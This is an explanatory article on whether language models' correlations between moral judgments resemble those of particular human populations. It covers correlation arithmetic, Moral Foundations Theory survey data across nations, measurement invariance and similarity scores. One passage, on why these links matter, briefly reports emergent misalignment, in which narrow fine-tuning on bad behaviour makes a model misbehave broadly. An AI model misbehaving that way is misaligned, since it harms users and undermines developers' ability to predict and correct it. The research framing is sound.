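# Whose moral correlations do language models resemble? Comparing models with human populations, eras and kinds of text

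## What a moral correlation is, in people and in language models

A moral correlation is how strongly judgments of one kind of wrong are associated with judgments of another. For example, someone strict about lying may also be strict about disloyalty, and that pairing is more common in some populations than in others. Psychologists have long measured these correlations in people. More recently, researchers have looked for them in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which raises the question of whose correlations the models have learned.

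In an invented example, populations A and B have five people each. Each person rates from 0 to 10 how wrong it is to cheat and how wrong it is to do something impure, such as a disgusting act that hurts nobody.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, A and B alike | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Impurity, population A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
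| Impurity, population B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings have the same average and spread in A and B. But in A, a person's view of cheating predicts their view of impurity well, while in B it doesn't predict it at all. Real populations can differ in this way. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues surveyed 19 nations on values including equality (everyone should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they earn). Belgium and the United Arab Emirates have nearly equal averages on both, but the two values correlate at −.04 among Belgian respondents and .47 among Emirati respondents.

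### The formula

Write $x_i$ for person $i$'s rating of cheating and $y_i$ for the same person's rating of impurity. The mean, the variance (how far ratings spread around the mean) and the covariance (whether the two ratings depart from their means together) are

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \qquad s_x^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \qquad \operatorname{cov}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

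and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{s_x\,s_y}$$

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to +1. In population A the products of the deviations are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, so the covariance is 8/5 = 1.6. Both variances are 2, so r = 1.6/2 = .8. In population B the products are −2, 2, 0, 2 and −2, which sum to 0, so r = 0.

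Adding three points to everyone's rating of cheating doesn't change r, so one population can be much harsher than another and still have the same correlations. The correlation is undefined when either variance is zero, because the formula then divides by zero. This rarely happens with people, who nearly always disagree a little, but it can happen with language models because they often give the same answer every time.

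Each pair of kinds of wrong has its own correlation, so five kinds give ten correlations and six give fifteen. The full set is the moral correlation structure, which is separate from how severely a population judges each kind of wrong on average.

### Three human quantities that are easy to confuse

The correlation in the example is calculated across people within one population. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* calls this an individual correlation, because each data point describes something indivisible, here a person. In a correlation across group averages, each data point is a whole group, and the result can be very different. In American data, native birth and literacy correlated at .118 across individuals and at −.526 across states.

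A small example reproduces the reversal. Suppose three countries have three people each, who rate cheating and impurity (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) in the first country; (3, 5), (4, 4), (5, 3) in the second; and (5, 7), (6, 6), (7, 5) in the third. Within each country, people who judge cheating more harshly judge impurity less harshly, and r = −1. The country averages are (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6), so across countries r = +1. Pooling all nine people gives r = .6, which describes neither relation. Inferring the individual relation from the group one is called the ecological fallacy, and it occurs in published work. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, discuss an analysis in which religiosity and life satisfaction correlate at −.50 across nations, although meta-analyses of individuals find that they are positively correlated.

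Moral data also show a gap of this kind, though not a reversal. Within the nations that Atari and colleagues surveyed, equality and proportionality correlate at .21 on average. Across the study's 19 pairs of national averages, the correlation is about .86. Part of the reason may be that people in different nations use the answer scale differently. Japan has the lowest average on five of the six values in the survey and Egypt the highest on five of the six, a pattern that differences in scale use could produce as easily as differences in morality.

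The remaining quantity, similarity of meaning, can be measured without respondents. "I believe chastity is an important virtue" and "I admire people who keep their virginity until marriage" are both items in that survey, and they are clearly close in meaning. Software can measure this closeness by turning each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. The resulting similarities predict patterns in human answers rather well. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, found that similarity of meaning explained 60–86% of the variance in response patterns on workplace surveys. Newer results are more modest but also show a positive relationship. For a 58-item questionnaire, *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* reports a rank correlation of .57 between the similarities in meaning and the correlations in people's answers.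 For a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, the best embedding in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* reached .77.

A model could reproduce much of a human correlation table just by recognizing which questions are about similar things, so a match is weak evidence that the model has learned a population's morality. But similarity of meaning can't fully explain the correlations in people's answers, because Belgians and Emiratis answered translations of the same questions and their correlations still differ. A claim that a model resembles one population in particular has to rest on these differences between populations.

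### Moral Foundations Theory, its two groups and its samples

To correlate judgments of wrongs, researchers have to sort the wrongs into harm categories, and most of those who study language models take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Some later versions add liberty. Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality, and wrote a new questionnaire with six items for each of the six foundations. Respondents rate how well statements of value describe them. In another instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, respondents read a description of a wrongful act and rate how wrong it is, which is closer to the example above. A rival school holds that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm, and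 Iurino and Saucier had difficulty fitting the five-foundation structure to answers from 27 countries.

The theory also predicts how the foundations should correlate. Care and fairness, the individualizing foundations, protect persons, while loyalty, authority and purity, the binding foundations, hold groups together. Correlations should therefore be high within each set of foundations and lower between the two sets. American data fit this well. In answers from 262,629 people in the United States, care and fairness form one cluster, almost separate from the other three foundations. Outside the United States, the division is often much weaker. Across 71 societies, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* finds a correlation of .81 between individualistic morality and the gap in relevance between individualizing and binding foundations. Because that correlation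 compares societies, it doesn't show whether the foundations in each set correlate among people within any one society.

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. Researchers often measure how WEIRD a population is by its cultural distance from the United States, on a scale where 0 means identical. New Zealand scores .053 and Egypt .234. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* that developers also trained models such as GPT chiefly on text by WEIRD people, most of it in English. A researcher who uses Americans as the reference population, the human sample for the comparison, may therefore well find a match, but can't tell without comparing other populations whether the model resembles Americans in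 particular or people in general.

### What a language model is, as far as needed here

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token may be a word or part of one. In pre-training, developers adjust billions of the network's internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text well, which produces a base model. Further training on how an assistant should reply turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that people chat with. Moral links could enter at either stage. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They concluded that the way moral foundations are arranged inside the models arises in pre-training, and that later training selectively rewires it.

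To produce an answer, the system draws words from the model's probabilities. If $z_i$ is the model's score for candidate word $i$, the chance of that word is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls the randomness. Near zero the likeliest word comes out every time. At 1 the words come out in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

The network turns text into probabilities through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. In the smaller models, each list has a few thousand numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can find a direction for unfairness by averaging the activations for texts about unfair acts and subtracting the average for contrasting texts. Projecting a new sentence's activations onto that direction (taking the inner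 product of the two lists) gives one number for how strongly unfairness is present in the sentence.

Researchers can also compare the directions themselves. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains a simple classifier for each foundation, takes its weights as the direction, and distinguishes three possible arrangements. If all the directions nearly coincide, the model has a single detector for moral content. If they are at right angles, the foundations are unrelated. If they fall in between, the foundations are distinct but have something in common.

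### One model is not a population

Computing r takes many pairs of numbers. If five people each rate cheating and impurity, they supply five pairs. A model that rates each once supplies only one pair, which isn't enough to compute a correlation, so researchers have to choose what to vary to get more.

| What varies | One data point | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | One more draw from the same model | One person, questioned again and again |
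| Prompts | Answers to one wording of the request | One person, questioned in different ways |
| Assigned personas | Answers in the role of a described person | Correlation across people, if the roles are true to life |
| Languages | Answers in one language | Correlation across country averages, loosely |
| Different models | One model's average scores | Correlation across group averages |
| Sentences projected on directions | One sentence's position on two directions | Correlation across sentences, using people's average ratings |

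Repeated runs are probably the worst choice, though they seem the natural one. Abdurahman and colleagues gave the new foundations questionnaire to GPT-3.5 a thousand times, with the settings at their most variable. The variance of its answers was still 43 to 121 times smaller than that of human answers, depending on the foundation, and the links between foundations looked substantially different from the human ones. They compare the procedure to asking one participant the same question over and over. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but a better model would not remove the objection. If each question goes to the model in a fresh conversation, the randomness in one answer is independent of the randomness in the next, so the expected correlation is zero whatever the model has learned. If the whole questionnaire goes into one conversation, the model continues a text that already contains its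 earlier answers, so r partly measures how closely it sticks to them.

Comparing different models gives real variation. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate 116 of the vignettes and correlated their average scores. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were most strongly correlated, as the theory predicts. Care was not strongly correlated with fairness, but it was correlated with authority and sanctity, which Kirgis attributes to every company wanting to avoid toxic output. This pattern describes the industry and doesn't show that care and authority are linked inside any one model, just as national averages don't describe individuals. Kuppens and Pollet also point out that neighbouring countries aren't independent data points because they share a history, and models from the same company surely have more in common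 than neighbouring countries do.

Varying the persona or the language of the prompt comes closer to imitating a population. But a persona's answers depend on what the model has learned about people of that description, including stereotypes.

When a correlation is computed across sentences, the model stays the same and the sentences vary. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness vary independently. They correlated the two across the sentences, using the models' ratings and, separately, the sentences' projections on a moral and a grammatical direction. People's average ratings of the same sentences correlate at .05, so a high correlation for a model means that it conflates two kinds of goodness that people distinguish. This is the entanglement in the title. The human and model figures are comparable because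 both are computed across sentences. Comparing either with a correlation across people would be a mistake, and both depend on which sentences the researchers chose.

### Why the links matter

Developers often change models' moral behaviour, usually one kind of conduct at a time. If a model represents two harms along overlapping directions, training that changes how it treats one may also change how it treats the other. Cho and colleagues suggest that such overlap may help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly, but they leave testing that connection to future work. The test is needed because a correlation in a model's answers, like one in a survey, doesn't prove that changing one judgment will change the other.

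If changing one of a model's moral judgments also changes the judgments correlated with it, it matters whose pattern of correlations the model has. Training a model with the American pattern to judge disobedience less harshly would probably make it judge disloyalty and impurity less harshly too, but leave its judgments of cruelty roughly unchanged. In a model where all the foundations are closely correlated, the same training could also soften its judgments of cruelty, and a developer who expected the American pattern might not check for this.

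## Choosing the human reference: how moral correlations differ between countries

To find out whether a model resembles Americans more than Egyptians, a researcher needs individual people's answers to the same questions from both countries. National averages are easy to find, but the correlations within a country can't be calculated from them. The most useful data are probably from Atari and colleagues, who collected them in May 2021 for the second of their three studies. A survey company recruited 3,902 people from online panels in 19 nations, 205 to 207 in each, stratified by age, gender and political orientation. Respondents answered in Spanish (six nations), English (five), Arabic (three), French (three), Japanese (one) or Russian (one). The United States, China and India are not among the 19 because the researchers had already used them to develop the questionnaire.

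The way the questionnaire was developed affects the correlations. The researchers cut 116 candidate statements to 36, and in the last round they dropped 14 because answers to them were related to more than one foundation. That is reasonable if the goal is six separate scales, but statements that appeal to both loyalty and purity also make the two correlate. The final questionnaire therefore probably shows weaker correlations than a random collection of moral statements would.

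Some statements still overlap between foundations. A statement's loading on a foundation is how strongly answers to it follow that foundation. "I think the human body should be treated like a temple" counts towards purity, yet it loads at .37 on authority and only .21 on purity. A statement about the loyalty of sports teams loads at .36 on authority and .10 on loyalty. Some of the correlation between authority and the other two binding foundations therefore comes from the wording of the statements. This matters a good deal if a model's correlations come from other sentences, but not much if the model answers the same 36 statements.

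### From correlations to a network

Six foundations give 15 correlations in each nation. Atari and colleagues report the national figures for only one of them, equality with proportionality, and summarize the rest as networks. (They have published the data, so anyone can compute the other 14.) In a network, each foundation is a point, and the line between two points is a partial correlation, meaning what remains of their correlation after removing what both share with the other foundations. If only one other foundation, $z$, is involved, the partial correlation of $x$ and $y$ is

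$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that loyalty and purity correlate at .50, and that each correlates at .70 with authority. The partial correlation between loyalty and purity, controlling for authority, is (.50 − .49)/.51, or about .02. The two are clearly linked in a table of ordinary correlations but hardly at all in a network of partial correlations, because authority accounts for nearly everything they share. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher who computes ordinary correlations for a model can't compare them with a published human network of partial correlations.

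In a small sample, chance alone makes most partial correlations differ from zero. Atari and colleagues therefore used the graphical lasso, which penalizes large values and sets the weakest lines to exactly zero. They then looked for groups with the Walktrap algorithm, which is based on random walks from point to point that take strong lines more often than weak ones. Short walks tend to stay inside a tightly connected set, so the algorithm merges points from which walks end up in similar places. The result is one or more groups, which the researchers call dimensions. They also computed each foundation's strength, the sum of the weights on its lines, and called the strongest foundation the most central.

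### One group or two

Americans' answers to the new questionnaire fall into two groups, as they did on the old five-foundation one. Among 515 Americans, care and equality form one group, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (the belief that people should get what they earn) form the other. Proportionality is therefore on the binding side, although the older theory counted fairness as individualizing. The third study, in which 82% of the respondents were American, correlated scores on the new questionnaire with scores on the old one. New care scores were almost uncorrelated with old scores for loyalty (−.02), authority (−.01) and purity (.02), while new authority scores correlated at .64 with old loyalty scores and .63 with old purity scores.

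Most of the 19 nations don't show this division. The paper reports one dimension in 16 samples and two in "four samples", but "four" is almost certainly a slip for three, because the paper names only three nations (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru) and the total is 19. In Ireland and New Zealand, the groups are roughly the American ones, with care and equality in one group and the other foundations in the second. In Peru, equality goes with purity, and care joins the remaining foundations. Even in these three nations, the two groups are moderately related.

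Atari and colleagues conclude that the complete separation of the two groups seems to be a WEIRD phenomenon, but their results fit a narrower description at least as well. The American pattern appeared in only two other countries, both rich and English-speaking. Belgium, France and Switzerland are also rich Western democracies, but each shows a single dimension. Language can't be the whole explanation, since Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans also answered in English and show one dimension. The American networks are based on 515 and 262,629 people, while the others are based on about 205 each, and the grouping of six points can change by chance in samples that small. Resampling the respondents would show how often the unexpected Peruvian grouping recurs.

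The correlation between equality and proportionality, the only one with national figures, is easier to assess. It ranges from −.04 in Belgium (95% confidence interval −.18 to .10) to .47 in the United Arab Emirates (.36 to .57). The standard deviation across the 19 nations is .13. Sampling error alone, with 205 people per nation, would produce a standard deviation of about .07, so roughly three quarters of the variance between nations reflects real differences. Unequal reliability doesn't explain the gap between Belgium and the Emirates either. Noise in a less reliable scale pulls correlations towards zero, but correcting for this with the paper's reliability figures only moves the two values to about −.05 and .52.

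A difference in answering style is harder to rule out. All 36 statements point the same way, so that agreeing always means caring more about the foundation. Suppose that two values are unrelated in a population and each has a variance of 1. Now suppose that everyone shifts all their answers up or down by a personal amount, because some people like to agree and others don't. If that amount has variance $v$, the answers correlate at

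$$r=\frac{v}{1+v}$$

With $v$ = .25 the correlation is .20, about the average across the 19 nations. With $v$ = .9 it is .47, the same as the Emirati figure. Emirati answers have the widest spread of the 19 nations on both care and proportionality. We would expect this if some respondents marked everything high and others didn't, but also if some Emiratis took morality as a whole more seriously than others.

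In both cases the data contain a general factor, a single dimension that makes all the judgments rise and fall together. A strong general factor makes a single group in the network more likely. The single dimension found in 16 nations could therefore mean that people there connect care with loyalty and purity, or that they use the answer scale in a particular way. Reverse-worded statements would help to separate the two explanations, but the questionnaire has none.

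### Cultural distance from the United States

Atari and colleagues also asked whether the networks change with cultural distance from the United States. The distance scale comes from Muthukrishna and colleagues, who adapted a measure that geneticists use for populations and applied it to answers from the World Values Survey. Take a yes-or-no question asked in two populations of equal size, where shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ say yes and $\bar p$ is the average of the two. The distance on that question is

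$$F=\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2/4}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

If 60% say yes in one population and 40% in the other, the distance is .01/.25 = .04. The distance is 1 if everyone says yes in one population and everyone says no in the other. The overall distance combines many questions. Egypt's score of .234 is the distance a single question would give if 74% said yes in one country and 26% in the other. New Zealand's .053 corresponds to about 62% and 38%.

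The calculation compares answers one question at a time, so it doesn't measure differences in correlations. The invented populations A and B in the first section gave the same set of ratings to each kind of wrong, so the distance between them is 0, although ratings of cheating and impurity correlate at .8 in one and 0 in the other. The distance also doesn't show the direction of a difference. Japan (.115) and Nigeria (.130) are almost equally far from the United States, but their average purity scores are 2.63 and 3.80 on the five-point scale.

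There is still some evidence that cultural distance predicts correlations. Authority is the most central foundation in 14 of the 19 nations. Loyalty is the most central in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. Care is more central in societies that are culturally further from the United States (r = .76, interval .36 to .92). Of the network results, this one matters most for comparisons with models, because it suggests that concern about suffering is more closely connected with the rest of morality in less WEIRD societies.

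The correlation of .76 is based on only 14 nations, because Belgium, Ireland, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have no distance score. The paper gives Kenya as an example of a less WEIRD society where care is central, even though Kenya can't have been included in the calculation. Five of the 14 are Spanish-speaking Latin American countries with similar scores, and Egypt's score is far higher than all the others. Even so, the care correlation would remain significant after correcting for tests of six foundations. The loyalty correlation (r = .62) would not, and those for equality and proportionality can't be distinguished from zero.

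The evidence on the equality–proportionality correlation is weaker still. Atari and colleagues report that the two values are more independent in WEIRDer nations (r = .40), but the standard error is .32. Belgium and the United Arab Emirates, the two extremes, have no distance score, so they can't be included in this estimate.

### Do the questions measure the same thing everywhere?

All these comparisons assume that the questionnaire works in the same way in each nation. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they test it with a model of how people answer. In that model, person $i$'s answer to statement $j$ is

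$$x_{ij}=\nu_j+\lambda_j\,\eta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is how much the person cares about the foundation, $\lambda_j$ is the statement's loading, $\nu_j$ is its intercept (the answer expected from someone whose concern for the foundation is at the zero point) and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Invariance comes in degrees. Configural invariance means that the same statements belong to the same foundations in every group. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts.

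Comparing correlations between countries requires less measurement invariance than comparing averages. If a statement about chastity has a higher intercept in Egypt, Egyptians agree with it more than their concern for purity would predict. This distorts Egypt's average but not its correlations, because adding a constant to every Egyptian's answer doesn't change the covariances. Loadings that differ between countries do distort correlations.

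Atari and colleagues tested loadings and intercepts with a method called alignment, which looks for the solution with the fewest large differences between groups. They accepted a foundation if no more than 25% of its parameters differed. With six statements and 19 nations, each foundation has 114 loadings and 114 intercepts. For purity, 39.5% of the intercepts differed, about 45 of them, so the researchers advise caution when comparing national averages on purity. Loyalty passed at 24.6%, but one more differing intercept would have put it over the limit. Far fewer loadings differed, with none for five of the foundations and 2.6% for purity.

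So the failure of purity is mainly a problem for studies that compare averages. It affects the finding that purity rises more steeply with distance from the United States than any other foundation, because purity averages are the least comparable. The result is reassuring for correlations, although about 205 people per nation is a small sample for detecting differences in loadings.

The six-foundation model also describes some nations' answers distinctly better than others'. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, is 0 for a model that does no better than treating all statements as unrelated and 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers often accept .90 and prefer .95. In the supplement to their paper, Atari and colleagues fit the model to each nation separately and get values from .79 in Argentina to .91 in the United Arab Emirates. Only the United Arab Emirates and New Zealand reach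 .90. After 21 adjustments that let pairs of similar statements share noise, eight nations reach it. Other measures of fit look better, and Atari and colleagues judge the fit acceptable in most countries.

Researchers disagree more sharply about the older questionnaire. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019) tested the questionnaire's 20-item short form on data from 30 societies and found the five foundations in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples. Iurino and Saucier gave the same short form to students in 27 countries and could not get the five-foundation model to work, though the two teams asked different questions of their data.

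| Analysis | Questionnaire | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doğruyol and colleagues | Old, 20 items | WEIRD against non-WEIRD, 30 societies | Five foundations in both groups, with different loadings |
| Iurino and Saucier | Old, 20 items | 27 countries, fitted one by one | Five foundations usually can't be estimated |
| Atari and colleagues | New, 36 items | 19 nations | Six foundations, loadings nearly equal, purity intercepts unequal |

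Doğruyol and colleagues sorted societies into two large groups. Large groups give steady estimates, but a model can fit a mixture of countries without fitting each country in it. Their abstract reports that loadings differ between the two groups. They found that the number of foundations and the assignment of statements to them were stable, but this leaves open whether correlations from the two groups are comparable.

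Iurino and Saucier fitted a model to each country separately, with samples of 139 to 411 people. In all nine countries of their first set, the model estimated at least one correlation between two foundations at more than 1, which is impossible. An estimate like this usually means that the data don't distinguish between the two foundations. They then loosened the model, letting some statements count towards several foundations, and tried it on new countries. It ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but in only two of the nine in the third. Their possible explanations include the short questionnaire, the fixed order of the questions and the small samples.

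The first set included the United States and Germany. The questionnaire did not fail in those countries because it was foreign to them, so the result counts against the 20-item form at least as much as against how widely the theory applies. Reviewers sometimes interpret the result differently. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality and related questionnaires, cites the 27-country study as evidence that the instrument has limited support outside the West, but says it appears to work well in Western societies.

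Iran provides better evidence of a cultural difference. *Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) compared Iranians with Americans on the old questionnaire and found that even configural invariance failed. The Iranian foundations formed one dense network, while the American ones formed two separate groups. Interviews with Iranians then pointed to an additional foundation, a set of honour-related values called Qeirat. Testing the existing statements for invariance could not have revealed it, because they cover only the values that researchers thought to ask about. Neither foundations questionnaire would show whether a language model had learned how Qeirat relates to loyalty and purity.

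### Two other sources of human correlations

The World Values Survey has interviewed people around the world in repeated waves since 1981, which also allows comparisons over time. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than 60 countries, usually with over a thousand people in each and mostly face to face. Interviewers name an act and ask whether it can ever be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The list includes cheating on taxes, taking a bribe, avoiding a fare, abortion, divorce, homosexuality, casual sex and euthanasia. Respondents are judging acts, so their answers are closer to ratings of how wrong something is than the self-descriptions in the foundations questionnaire are.

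The seventh wave covers 19 acts, which gives up to 171 pairwise correlations per country, though some countries leave out sensitive questions. Researchers usually divide the acts into personal-sexual ones, such as abortion and homosexuality, and dishonest-illegal ones, such as bribery and tax fraud. The correlation between the two groups is the most relevant for a comparison with models because it shows how far people who are strict about sex are also strict about money. Other researchers use individual items. For instance, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* combines homosexuality, abortion and divorce into a measure of freedom-of-choice values.

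The list has hardly anything on disloyalty or disobedience, and it covers cruelty only in a few questions about violence. Most people say bribery and theft are never justified. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the variance is small and a few unusual respondents can determine the correlation.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten values: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz arranged them in a circle in roughly that order, with self-direction next to universalism. People who rank one value highly tend to rank its neighbours highly and the values opposite it low. For example, benevolence and universalism are opposite power and achievement. Ten values give 45 correlations. Schwartz and others have tested the arrangement in about 80 countries, which makes it one of the most widely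 tested correlation patterns in psychology.

The circle depends on a correction, however. Because some people rate everything as important, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. The corrected scores of every person then sum to zero, which forces the correlations down. If $k$ values have equal variances, their average correlation must be

$$\bar r=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

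or −.11 for ten values, whatever people believe. The correction removes most of the general factor, whether it comes from answering style or from real moral seriousness. A researcher who compares corrected human values with a model's uncorrected ratings will find a difference that comes from arithmetic.

Schwartz's values are guiding principles rather than judgments of wrongdoing, and some of them, such as hedonism and stimulation, have little to do with morality. Still, they overlap with the moral foundations. In the mostly American sample of Atari and colleagues' third study, a group of Schwartz's items on tradition, obedience and social order correlates at .76 with authority, .71 with loyalty and .68 with purity, but only .12 with care. Benevolence correlates almost equally with care (.50) and authority (.48), so it isn't clearly an individualizing value. The items on social justice and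 equality correlate more strongly with care (.51) than with the equality foundation (.29), probably because that foundation's statements are mostly about equal incomes.

The survey behind *Everyday norms* covers 25,422 people in even more societies (90). But its main moral scale makes respondents choose, for example, between causing someone pain and being disloyal to their kin, so every answer in favour of care is also an answer against loyalty. This format suits the scale's purpose of ranking societies on a single dimension, but it can't show whether people who care more about suffering also care more about loyalty.

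| Human data | What people rate | Correlations per population | Populations | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New foundations questionnaire | How well statements of value describe them | 15, among six foundations | 19 nations, about 205 people each | Honour, liberty; the United States, China and India |
| World Values Survey | Whether acts can be justified | Up to 171, among 19 acts | More than 60 countries | Loyalty, authority, most forms of cruelty |
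| Schwartz's values | Importance as guiding principles | 45, among ten values | About 80 countries | Judgments of wrongdoing |
| *Everyday norms* scale | Which of two wrongs to avoid | None between foundations | 90 societies | Any positive link between care and loyalty |

### A nation, a subgroup or the world

Comparing a model with one nation allows the most definite claim, but only if there are other nations to contrast it with. With 205 people from each nation, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about .14, and a single correlation has to differ by about .2 between two nations for the difference to be convincing. The United Arab Emirates and Belgium differ by .51, but neighbouring countries mostly won't differ enough on any one pair of foundations. A claim that a model resembles the French more than the Belgians would therefore need larger samples or a consistent difference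 across many pairs.

Nations may also be the wrong unit of comparison. Among 3,527 Christians, Muslims and people without a religion in the 19 nations, religious group accounts for 46% of the variance in purity but only 8% in care. These are differences in averages, and they overlap with nationality, since 94% of the Egyptian sample and 97% of the Moroccan one are Muslim. Correlations can also differ within a country, as Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues found when they compared political groups. Conservatives' moral foundations were more densely connected than liberals'. A national correlation table combines such groups, so a model could match one of them well but the nation poorly.

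Splitting a sample of 205 in half, however, raises the margin of error to about .20, so subgroup comparisons need surveys designed for them. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) analyses answers to the new questionnaire from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, a sample large enough to bring the margin down to about .06. But a model that matched these trainee teachers would not necessarily match Ghanaians in general.

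The average of the correlations within nations, reported together with how much they vary, is a better reference for people in general than a single world pool. Pooling everyone mixes correlations within nations with differences between them, as in the first section's example of three countries. From the national means and standard deviations that Atari and colleagues report, the pooled correlation of equality and proportionality comes to about .29, compared with an average of .21 within nations. The distortion is probably larger for pairs that involve purity, because differences between nations make up about 30% of the pooled variance in purity and about 10% in equality. Pooling also requires a choice of weights. With equal samples, New Zealand counts as much as Nigeria, and if the data included China and India, they would dominate a pool weighted by population.

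Online panels limit all three choices. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were educated enough to complete an online survey and that none came from a traditional small-scale community. The resulting error is probably largest in countries where fewer people are online, which are often the ones researchers want to contrast with the West. The people missing from the panels probably also wrote little of the text that language models learn from, so a model may match an online sample more closely than it matches the nation. Researchers can partly check this with the World Values Survey's face-to-face interviews by computing the correlations separately for people with more and less schooling and seeing which group the model is closer to.

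## Scoring how far two sets of correlations resemble each other

A researcher can score the similarity between a table of correlations from people and one from a model in several ways. The choice matters because two reasonable scores can match the same model with different populations. An invented example has four moral categories: harm (hurting someone), cheating, disloyalty and impurity.

| Pair | Population A | Population B | Model |
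|---|---|---|---|
| Harm–cheating | .6 | .4 | .7 |
| Harm–disloyalty | .1 | .4 | .5 |
| Harm–impurity | .1 | .3 | .5 |
| Cheating–disloyalty | .2 | .4 | .5 |
| Cheating–impurity | .1 | .3 | .5 |
| Disloyalty–impurity | .6 | .4 | .7 |

In A, people who are strict about harm tend to be strict about cheating, and people who are strict about disloyalty tend to be strict about impurity, but the other correlations are weak. In B, every judgment correlates moderately with every other. The model has the same two close pairs as A, but all its correlations are higher.

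### Pattern and level

Write $a_k$ for the human correlation of pair $k$, $m_k$ for the model's, and $K$ for the number of pairs. The pattern score is the ordinary correlation, calculated across pairs instead of people:

$$r_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,m)}{s_a\,s_m}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the two lists. The score is .99 for A and .50 for B, so the model seems to resemble A. Neuroscientists use the same idea, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brain activity with computer models. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, point out that adding a constant to every entry of a table, or multiplying every entry by a positive constant, doesn't change such a score. A population with A's correlations divided by ten would therefore also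 score .99, although its moral judgments would be almost unrelated to each other.

The root-mean-square difference compares the values themselves:

$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (a_k-m_k)^2}$$

Smaller is better here, and the result is .31 for A and .22 for B. Now the model seems to resemble B. The two scores disagree because the squared difference has three parts:

$$\text{RMSD}^2=(\bar a-\bar m)^2+(s_a-s_m)^2+2\,s_a s_m(1-r_{\text{pattern}})$$

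The first part is the difference in average level, the second is the difference in spread, and only the third depends on the pattern. For A, the squared difference is .098, with .080 from level and less than .001 from pattern. For B, it is .047, with .040 from level and .004 from pattern. In this example, the root-mean-square difference therefore mostly reflects the difference in averages.

Whether level should count depends on what causes it. Suppose that people in A also differ in how readily they agree with statements, and that the variance of this tendency is two thirds that of their other answers. By the reasoning in the previous section, every correlation $r$ becomes $(r+v)/(1+v)$ with $v=2/3$. A's correlations become .76, .46, .46, .52, .46 and .76, and the difference from the model falls from .31 to .05, while the pattern score stays at .99. If level reflects answering style, it should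 be discarded, but if people really connect all wrongs with each other, the pattern score misses a difference that matters. A researcher should report both level and pattern because they are separate aspects of resemblance.

### Scores that compare dimensions

Other scores first reduce each table to a few dimensions and compare the categories' loadings on them. In the example, the first principal component, the single dimension that accounts for the most variance, is a general factor. Its loadings are .82 for all four categories in the model, between .66 and .70 in A, and between .67 and .77 in B. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two lists of loadings, $x_j$ and $y_j$:

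$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2\,\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

φ is calculated like a correlation, but without subtracting the averages. Multiplying all the loadings by a positive constant doesn't change it, but adding a constant does. If the loadings in each list are all positive and roughly equal, φ is always close to 1. In the example, φ is 1.00 for both A and B, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

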